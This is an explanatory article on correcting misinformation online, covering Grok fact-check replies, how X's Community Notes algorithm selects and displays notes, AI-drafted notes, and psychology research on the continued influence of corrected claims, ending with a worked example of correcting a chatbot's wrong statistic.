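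An AI label on the post itself avoids the problem of buried replies. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed invented posts to 1,450 Republicans. The posts endorsed real statements by Trump, most of which were false. Taken together, the fact-check labels lowered the share of misleading posts that people reacted to, shared or commented on from 57.5% to 55.7%. Labels attributed to AI worked best, and labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. The experiment measured engagement, not belief, and the overall effect was small even though everyone had the label in front of them.

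The answers that people get on X also cite sources less often than those in the experiments. He and colleagues instructed their chatbots to cite at least three sources where possible, and 96% of first answers contained at least one citation. Of the Grok replies that Wack and Warren analysed, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. A reader who gets a reply without a source can ask Grok for the page behind its verdict and open it. If she posts the link and the relevant sentence under the original post, other readers can check the verdict too.

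## Community Notes: corrections selected by user ratings

A correction in the comments may sit below dozens of other comments, and readers can't easily tell whether it is right. X's Community Notes address both problems. Users write and rate the notes, and X puts a note with good enough ratings directly under the post, where almost anyone who reads the post will see it. For such a note, r and n in the formula for comments are close to 1. But most notes never appear, and many of the rest appear only after most of the post's audience has already seen it.

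### From proposal to display

X calls people who join the programme contributors. They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes often enough. A note's writer labels the post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

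X doesn't ask contributors for their points of view. It infers them from the ratings, with a model that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted to 212.9 million ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Viewpoints are positions on a single line with 0 in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side of 0, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. A note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and X mainly uses this number to decide whether to display the note.

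In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of 0, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes get 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from camp +1 | 90, all helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful and 10 not |
| Ratings from camp −1 | 10, none helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful and 10 not |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
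| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |

For Note A, the model has to predict a rating of 1 from the first camp and 0 from the second:

- 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1
- 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

For Note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8 from both camps. X has long set its main threshold at a helpfulness of 0.40, so it displays Note B but not Note A, even though more people liked Note A. Another thousand positive ratings from the first camp would barely change Note A's score.

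If the ten critics of Note A had never rated it, any helpfulness and viewpoint values that add up to 0.7 would fit the ratings. The algorithm chooses among them by penalising large values, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint. Because the weight on helpfulness is five times as large, the algorithm assigns about 0.58 to viewpoint and only 0.12 to helpfulness. Praise from one camp therefore raises a note's helpfulness only slightly until people from the other camp have rated the note too.

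### Further conditions and later changes

Besides meeting the threshold, a note must have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, which Note A only just fails, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X has added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a new way of combining ratings called the Gaussian model. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a new scoring method was piloted in November 2025 because of criticism that notes appear too slowly. All these models still place each rater on a single line.

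Since March 2025, X has also delayed every qualifying note by 30 minutes to collect more ratings. It extends the delay to as much as 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its status.

Of the 43,782 notes in Chuai and colleagues' data that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, 30.2% later disappeared. Displayed notes receive a burst of new ratings. Contributors who usually agree with the writer mostly rate the note helpful, while those who usually disagree mostly rate it unhelpful. This can bring the note's helpfulness score back below the threshold for display. Notes disappeared more often from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential users.

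Whether a note can be displayed also depends on how its writer labels the post. Wack and Warren audited the published code in August 2026 and found that only notes labelling a post misleading can qualify. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending posts that users had asked Grok about. X displayed none of them, although raters had marked such notes "helpful" more often than critical ones (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). So if commenters wrongly attack a true figure, X can't display a Community Note defending it.

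### How many notes appear

About one in ten proposed notes appears on X. The research papers and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, which describes a searchable database of notes, give nearly the same share.

| | Notes counted | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | 437,396 notes, November 2022 to July 2024 | 10.0% (at any time) |
| Social Media Lab | 2.18 million notes | 10.9% |
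| Andreou and Sirivianos | 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings, up to June 2026 | 10.85% |
| Wack and Warren | All 3.13 million notes, January 2021 to October 2026 | 8.5% |

The last figure is lower partly because it includes the notes defending a post. Without them, the share is about 10.6%.

X displays notes on some subjects far more often than on others. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, it displayed 27.2% of notes about scams and 21.7% about AI and technology, but only 7.4% about elections and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. People in both camps recognise a fake giveaway, but they often disagree about what makes a political claim misleading.

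These percentages are shares of notes, but a reader also needs to know how many posts have one. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% had one on display. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. Only one of 5,384 questioned replies had a note, so a false answer that Grok posts in a thread will almost certainly not get one.

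NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, got a similar result for the US midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard studied had no note. That figure comes from the article's opening summary, which the newspaper labels as AI-generated. According to the same summary, notes corrected 13 of "dozens" of false posts. If 13 is 6.9% of the total, there were about 190 posts, which is more than "dozens" suggests, so the figure is worth checking in NewsGuard's own report before quoting it.

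### How much of the audience has gone

In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post, and only 5.7% of these notes were up before the first question. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median time between post and request was six hours. Adding the two medians would put a typical note at about 13 hours after the post, but this is only a rough estimate because the samples differ and medians don't strictly add up.

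To estimate how many readers a note misses, assume that half of the views still to come arrive in every period of length h. If the note appears after time t, the share of the audience that has already gone is

1 − 0.5^(t/h)

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) measured how views of tweets accumulate and estimated a median half-life of about 80 minutes. Posts that attract notes are usually more popular than the median tweet, and reposts keep bringing them new readers, so the table also includes longer, assumed half-lives.

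| Note appears after | h = 80 minutes | h = 3 hours | h = 6 hours | h = 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (X's minimum wait) | 23% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 7.3 hours | 98% | 81% | 57% | 34% |
| 13.3 hours | Over 99% | 95% | 78% | 54% |

*Share of a post's eventual views that come before the note*

Under most of these assumptions, more than half of readers never see the note. X could reach some of them afterwards. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, reports that Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that X would send people direct messages about notes, though X seems to have been doing this already.

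### Effects on sharing and deletion

Posts with notes are more popular and more often false than posts without them, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't show what the notes do. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) started from about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. For each post whose note was displayed, they built a weighted average of posts without a displayed note, choosing the weights so that its reposts, likes and views matched those of the noted post until the note appeared. They used any later gap between the two to estimate the note's effect.

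After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%, likes by 44% and views by 14% relative to the twin. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12%, 13% and 6%, because much of the activity came before the note.

If a note cuts later views by 14% and total views by 6%, roughly 40% of the views must have come after it. This fits a viewing half-life of six hours or more much better than one of 80 minutes. Since 7.0% of questioned false posts had a note, this suggests that only about 3% of the views of such posts came with a correction (0.07 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03). The true share may be somewhat higher, because popular posts are more likely to get notes.

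The twin method matches posts on past reposts, but that doesn't account for how plainly false they are. Contributors from both camps agree most easily about plainly false posts, and critical replies may be discouraging people from sharing those posts at the same time as the notes.

Two other studies looked at whether people delete their posts after a note is displayed on them. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel (2024) compared changes over time in posts with and without a displayed note, and estimated that a note made deletion 80% more likely. Gao, Zhang and Rui (2025) compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display, and found an increase of 32%. Their comparison is more convincing because a post whose note scores 0.41 should differ very little from one whose note scores 0.39, except that readers can see the first note. But their result applies mainly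 to notes that barely qualify, and a note with overwhelming support might embarrass someone more.

Deleting a post stops it from spreading a false figure further, but it also removes the note. Someone who saw the figure and comes back later will not find the correction.

### Effects on belief and trust

None of these results shows that anyone changed their mind. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people what they believe, because a reader may believe a post and still not repost it, knowing that her followers would see the note too.

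Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some misleading and some not. They randomly assigned participants to see the misleading posts with either a short warning label, attributed to experts or to other users, or the full text of a Community Note. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more than the labels, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts.

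The higher trust seems to have come mostly from the explanation in the note, since labels attributed to other users had no similar advantage. This is encouraging for anyone who writes corrections, because an explanation doesn't depend on X's algorithm. It is slightly at odds with the finding that ordinary objections in comments work about as well without evidence as with it. But people here rated their trust in a correction, which can rise without a matching change in what they believe about the post.

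The experiment also can't show how people react to notes in their own feeds, because every misleading post came with a correction from the start, whereas most misleading posts on X have none. In a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made other false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes have the same effect, readers may assume that a made-up percentage without a note has been checked, when usually nobody has checked it or the raters have not agreed.

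### Notes drafted by AI

Since July 2025, developers have been able to use Grok or another model to build AI systems that propose notes on X. These AI-written notes have to pass the same rating test as everyone else's (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach, in which both people and language models write notes but only people decide which ones to show.

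By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI system with the randomly assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle. It had written 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than twice as many as the runner-up, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). Raters had found 174 of them (15%) helpful, compared with about 10% of notes in general. The comparison slightly favours the AI, because at first X let AI writers propose notes only on posts where users had asked for one. X has since introduced "collaborative notes", which an AI system drafts on request and contributors improve through ratings and suggestions.

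AI note writers can shorten the wait for a first draft, but people still need to rate each note. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data had 37 ratings, and notes with few ratings seldom appeared. If AI systems double the number of proposed notes and the number of raters stays the same, each note may get fewer ratings. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings track note quality after accounting for viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model on heavily rated notes.

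A "helpful" rating also doesn't guarantee that the rater checked the note's evidence. A language model can invent that evidence, and the rating model doesn't record whether raters opened the link before rating the note.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system that Meta has run on Facebook, Instagram and Threads since 2025. In the United States, it replaced a programme that relied on professional fact-checkers. Each note must contain one link, and people who usually disagree must find it helpful. When Meta asked for advice on expanding the system, it listed advertisements and private posts among the content that could not receive notes, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

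Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes for September 2026, and said that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. The 200 million includes people who saw only one note all month, and it doesn't show how many false posts viewers saw without a note. Mantzarlis (2026) gives a better measure in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

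The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta dropped its fact-checkers there. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that some of the notes contributors added to politicians' posts did not check a fact. Meta is nevertheless expanding Community Notes. In September 2026, it began a test in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina, according to *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026).

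TikTok announced its own version, Footnotes, in 2025. It also relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, but TikTok introduced it in the US to supplement professional fact-checking, not replace it.

### What the agreement rule gains and loses

The rule makes it hard for one side to use notes against the other. If X displayed whatever most raters liked, the larger camp could attach its opinions to any post. Note A, with 90% approval, would have appeared. A reader who sees a note on X knows that it has persuaded people with different views, which she can't know about a comment with 200 likes. The effects on sharing also depend on people taking notes seriously, which they might stop doing if notes began to look partisan.

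The most divisive false posts are the least likely to get a note, because even a factually correct note is not selected if one political camp refuses to rate it helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes alongside data on political views in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm selected notes with support across party lines, and that this left polarising content with too few corrections.

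Organised groups can manipulate these ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes an account that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had qualified for display within about three hours, but lost that status roughly a day later. Goyal and colleagues point to a related weakness in the scoring model. It treats new raters as neutral until it has enough data to estimate their viewpoints, and it gives raters who appear neutral the most influence on a note's score.

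Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second division among raters, besides politics, can block a note. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and official statistics. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little of this second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. This could affect corrections to health figures in particular, since the best source is often an official agency. However, the notes that caused the most of this division also scored low on helpfulness after the researchers adjusted for both divisions, so some may have been worse notes.

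For a made-up figure on an uncontroversial subject, such as poetry and memory, the main obstacle is probably getting enough people to rate a note about it, rather than the agreement rule, since neither camp has a reason to defend the 27%. Notes in Greek, for example, typically attract about half as many ratings as the average note, and X displays 7.8% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the share of Greek notes displayed rose to 11.7% and the gap disappeared. A contributor who sees a proposed note on an obscure statistic can therefore help a good deal by opening its source and rating it, even if she never writes a note.

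## After the correction: what readers keep

A false claim can still affect readers' reasoning when the subject comes up again, even if they believed a correction in a note or comment and remember it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

The standard demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire and is best known from a 1994 article by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Their earlier paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), describes two such experiments. In the first, 61 students read 13 short messages about the fire investigation. Two groups read an early message saying that oil paint and gas cylinders were in a closet near a short circuit. One of these groups later read that the closet had held no such materials, while the other read no correction. A third group learned only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas.

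The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, hardly fewer than the 3.88 from students who had read no correction. Yet 80% of those who had read the correction recalled it. The third group gave an average of only 1.13 such answers, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold.

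Students therefore used the paint and gas when these explained the fire, and remembering them was not enough. Something similar may be true of figures. A manager who uses "lunchtime walks cut sick leave by 40%" to explain why her own team is rarely ill may find the claim harder to give up than someone who only read it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments concerned causes, not numbers.

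In the second experiment, some of the 81 students got a replacement explanation along with the correction, namely that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags.

| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
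| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

With the last group as the baseline, the uncorrected claim added 2.22 answers. A plain denial left 2.04 of them, or 92%, while a denial with an alternative cause left 0.50, or 23%. The 92% is probably too high, because the baseline group had arson to explain the fire and the students who read only a denial did not. Students given the alternative still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as before.

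The effect may be smaller than the early work suggests. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided 60 points among possible explanations. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 points to explanations based on the report, compared with 15.8 from people who had never read it. The difference was d = 0.69, less than half the original 1.52. With so few participants, the true value could lie between 0.08 and 1.29.

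Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between the groups in an earlier attempt, which Laurent and colleagues discuss. But their control group read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, which may have given them the idea. A commenter who debunks a figure that hardly anyone has seen could likewise introduce readers to it.

### Why the false claim survives

According to the retrieval account, readers store both the claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. According to the updating account, the problem starts earlier, during reading. Readers build a mental picture of the event, which psychologists call a situation model, and the false claim connects some of its parts. Removing the claim would leave a gap, so they revise the picture only partly.

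Both accounts predict that people will rely on a withdrawn claim, which makes them hard to separate. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) separated them by varying when readers learned who was speaking. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then that no evidence incriminated the company. The claim and its withdrawal could each come from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half the participants learned about each source just before reading its statement. The others learned only after they had taken the statement in, but before the final questions.

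If people go wrong when they retrieve the information, learning the sources at any time before the final questions should affect their answers. If they go wrong while updating, the sources should matter only when people learn them early. The results favoured the updating explanation. When people learned the sources early, a credible claimant strengthened the false claim's influence (a standardised effect of 0.35) and a credible corrector weakened it (−0.32). When they learned the sources late, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, and neither was reliable.

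Updating doesn't fully explain the corrector's effect, since part of it did not pass through the situation models that Hey and colleagues measured. They also asked people to interpret the story halfway through, which may have encouraged more updating than usual. Still, the result is a reason to name the source at the start of a correction.

Some readers remember a correction but don't believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which more than 40% of those who remembered a correction doubted it. These doubters relied on the false information about as much as people who had never seen a correction. So some readers who seem to have forgotten a correction, or failed to update on it, may just disagree with it.

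In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who received a detailed warning about the continued influence effect relied less on withdrawn information, but still relied on it to some extent.

### How much influence remains

On average across studies, false claims keep a small influence after they are corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of r = −0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections removed the influence completely. That corresponds to d ≈ 0.1, about a seventh of the effect in the French replication. More influence remained when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, or when the correction came late.

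Corrections have a larger effect. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, estimated it at r = 0.35, or d ≈ 0.75. But the average r was 0.48 for claims researchers made up for experiments and only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. A figure invented by a chatbot falls somewhere between the two, because people encounter it outside a laboratory but it is too new for anyone to have believed it for years.

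A much-cited 2023 meta-analysis of scientific misinformation by Chan and Albarracín seems to contradict this. They found an average effect of d = 0.11, which is not reliably different from zero, and in their summary they described attempts to debunk such claims as unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this average mixes how much belief a correction removes with how much of the false claim's effect remains. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction has removed half of the increase, but averaging the 20 points removed with the 20 that remain, counted as negative, gives zero.

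Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, calculated separate averages of d = 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend combining the two, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both. But they put the effect of correction at 0.39 and deny having suggested that corrections do nothing. Both sides therefore accept that corrections reduce belief in false scientific claims but don't eliminate it. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages because the underlying studies are too different to combine.

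### How corrections fade

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) tested fact-checks of 21 widely shared false claims on 17,681 people during the 2020 US election campaign. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a fact-check then lowered belief by 10.5 points. People who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither. This looks like the opposite of continued influence, but the researchers asked directly whether each claim was accurate, while Johnson and Seifert looked for traces of the misinformation in answers to other questions.

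About 66% of the fact-checks' effect remained after a week, and 50% after more than two weeks. In an earlier study by Porter and Wood, which Coppock and colleagues cite, 40% remained after two weeks. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, its half-life is

t × ln(0.5) / ln(share left after time t)

This gives a half-life of 12 days for the one-week result and 11 days for Porter and Wood's. At those rates, around 15% of the effect would remain after a month. That estimate may be too low, because a 12-day half-life implies that at most 44% of the effect would have remained at Coppock and colleagues' last survey, when 50% did.

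In other studies, the effects faded faster. Fact-checks of COVID-19 myths initially cut the perceived accuracy of the myths by 30% in the United States and 45% in Great Britain, but researchers detected no effect when they surveyed the same people again weeks later. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects had largely disappeared within two weeks.

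Forgetting seems to be a large part of the reason. Swire-Thompson and colleagues corrected 16 false claims for 410 people, then asked them immediately and a month later what they believed and what the researchers had told them. They measured how far each person's belief returned to its starting point:

(belief a month later − belief just after the correction) / (belief before − belief just after the correction)

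Someone who rates a claim 7 out of 10 before the correction, 2 just after it and 4 a month later has regained 2 of the 5 points of belief they lost, which gives a score of 0.4. Memory for the correction explained 66% of the variation in these scores. Over the month, forgetting quadrupled, while the share of cases in which people remembered the correction but rejected it stayed about the same. Of the participants who believed the false claims after a month, 57% thought the researchers had told them the claims were true.

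Belief may also partly shape memory, since someone who believes a claim may assume that the researchers confirmed it. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), from the same research group as the experiments by Chae and colleagues, suggests another explanation, that people still know the truth but no longer have it at the front of their minds. Reminders to think about accuracy made the corrections last longer, which fits this view, but a reminder could also help people recall a correction they had nearly forgotten.

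### Whether corrections backfire

The familiar idea that corrections make believers more stubborn owes much to *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 article by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They had students read mock news stories, some of which included a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it did. Researchers call this a backfire effect.

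Later studies mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Porter and Wood (2019), whose results Coppock and colleagues summarise, tested corrections on 63 issues. The corrections made beliefs more accurate on over 96% of the issues and backfired on none. In Coppock and colleagues' own experiments, 20 of 24 tests showed a reliable fall in false belief and none showed a rise, even though the claims were political and the campaign was under way. Backfire may still occur in some people or on some subjects, but fear of it is a poor reason to leave a false figure uncorrected.

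Another proposed backfire effect comes from familiarity rather than politics. A correction has to mention the false claim, and repetition makes claims feel truer (the illusory truth effect), so a reader who forgets the correction might believe the claim more than before. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* by showing people corrections that contained only the false detail labelled as false, only the true detail, or both. All three lowered average belief, and corrections with both details worked best after a week and after a month. People also spent longer on these, which may explain some of the advantage.

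The worry had some basis, because when people did not recognise that a headline had been corrected, their belief fell little and in some cases rose above its starting level. But the average result was an improvement. *Debriefing works* reports an even better outcome for fabricated news stories that researchers had later exposed as fake. At a follow-up, people rated the stories they had seen before as less true than new fabricated ones (18.9 against 22.1), which reverses the usual effect of repetition.

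### Estimates, attitudes and decisions

People can accept a corrected figure without changing their related opinions. Nyhan and colleagues (2020) tested a fact-check that compared Donald Trump's claims about rising crime with official crime statistics. It made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but did not detectably change what supporters or opponents thought of him. Coppock and colleagues likewise found that fact-checks moved feelings towards politicians and political groups by less than a quarter of a point out of 100.

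Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) found the same pattern for immigration. Americans tend to overestimate the share of the population born abroad. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, giving people the correct share lowered their estimates but barely changed their attitudes to immigration. The researchers suggest that the attitude may come first. Someone who feels there are too many immigrants may guess a high number because of that feeling, and correcting the guess does not change the feeling.

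Attitudes are a poor test of whether a numerical correction has worked. A person's view of a politician rests on much more than one crime figure, so someone who accepts the correction may reasonably change that view only a little.

Decisions can also stay the same for good reasons. Suppose sick leave costs an employer $100,000 a year, and she is considering a $20,000 walking programme that she has read cuts sick leave by 40%. The programme is worth its cost if the cut is more than 20%. If a correction lowers her estimate to 25%, she expects to save $25,000 and should still go ahead. If it lowers her estimate to 10%, she expects to save only $10,000 and should decide against it. A researcher who recorded only her decision would conclude that the first correction had failed, although it had reduced the error in her estimate by 15 percentage points.

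Less reasonably, the employer may accept the lower figure but keep her decision because she still feels that walking "obviously" works, having forgotten that the 40% convinced her. She can guard against this by asking whether she would start the programme today if she had seen only the corrected figure. She should also work out the new estimate from the source, because lowering the 40% until it feels right would leave her anchored to it.

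### The person corrected

Most of the experiments on comments measured what onlookers believed, but Mosleh and colleagues (2021) studied the people who had posted the false claims. In a field experiment on Twitter, they replied publicly to 2,000 users who had shared false political news, giving each a link to a fact-checking website. Afterwards, the users retweeted news from lower-quality sources than before, and their retweets became more partisan and more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change reliably.

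Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a public correction draws people's attention away from accuracy, perhaps towards how they look to others. The researchers measured what people shared next, not whether they still believed the original story, so some users may have accepted the correction but resented it. The results also concern political news. Someone who posts a wrong figure from a chatbot may back down more easily because she can blame the chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this.

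A public reply can therefore help the audience while annoying the author. If the post is not spreading quickly, a commenter could first ask the author privately to fix it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, so an author's own correction may also convince more readers. If the author doesn't respond, the commenter can still post a public reply written for other readers.

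### A worked correction

Suppose somebody posts an AI summary claiming that text reminders cut late returns at a library by 62%. The library, its report and all the numbers here are invented. A commenter finds the report and writes:

> The Harnby library report (page 12) shows that text reminders cut late returns by 38%, not 62%. Late returns fell from 50 to 31 per 1,000 loans. 31 is 62% of 50, so the AI summary probably reported the remaining share as the reduction.

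She adds a link to the report. The comment states both figures, but their order probably doesn't matter. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people, in which this format worked no better than stating the false claim first and then the facts. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

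| Choice | Support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the right number | Johnson and Seifert: a replacement cause worked better than a denial | Moderate, but the study concerned causes, not figures |
| Repeat the wrong number and reject it | Wahlheim and colleagues: corrections with both details lasted best | Moderate, since readers also spent longer on them |
| Name the source first | Hey and colleagues: a source's credibility mattered only when readers knew it early | Weak, from one experiment with a different kind of text |
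| Explain the error | Walter and Tukachinsky: coherent corrections worked better | Weak and indirect |

The link is there for readers who want to check, since links had no consistent effect on belief in the experiments on comments.

The explanation of the error has the weakest evidence behind it. In the warehouse story, the arson explained the fire, not how the false report about the closet came about. The commenter is also guessing, because she can't see how the model produced the 62%. She should keep the word "probably", and leave the explanation out if she has no good guess. The explanation's main advantage is that readers can check it with a calculator.

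Sometimes there is no right number to give. Illingworth's paper didn't measure any effect on memory, so a commenter can't replace the 27% with another percentage. She can still say that the paper interpreted five poems from community workshops. That gives readers something true to remember about the paper, and is probably better than writing only "this is false".

Readers may even remember the correction better if it is posted below the claim. In two experiments with 2,683 people, "true" and "false" tags shown after a headline improved people's judgement a week later more than tags shown before or alongside it. But the effect will fade, so the commenter should post the correction again if the 62% figure resurfaces, although the evidence for repetition is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, a second round of fact-checks did not make the effect last.

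If a reader has already put the 62% in a presentation, she can avoid relying on her memory by changing it to 38% as soon as she reads the comment and adding the report's page number beside the new figure.
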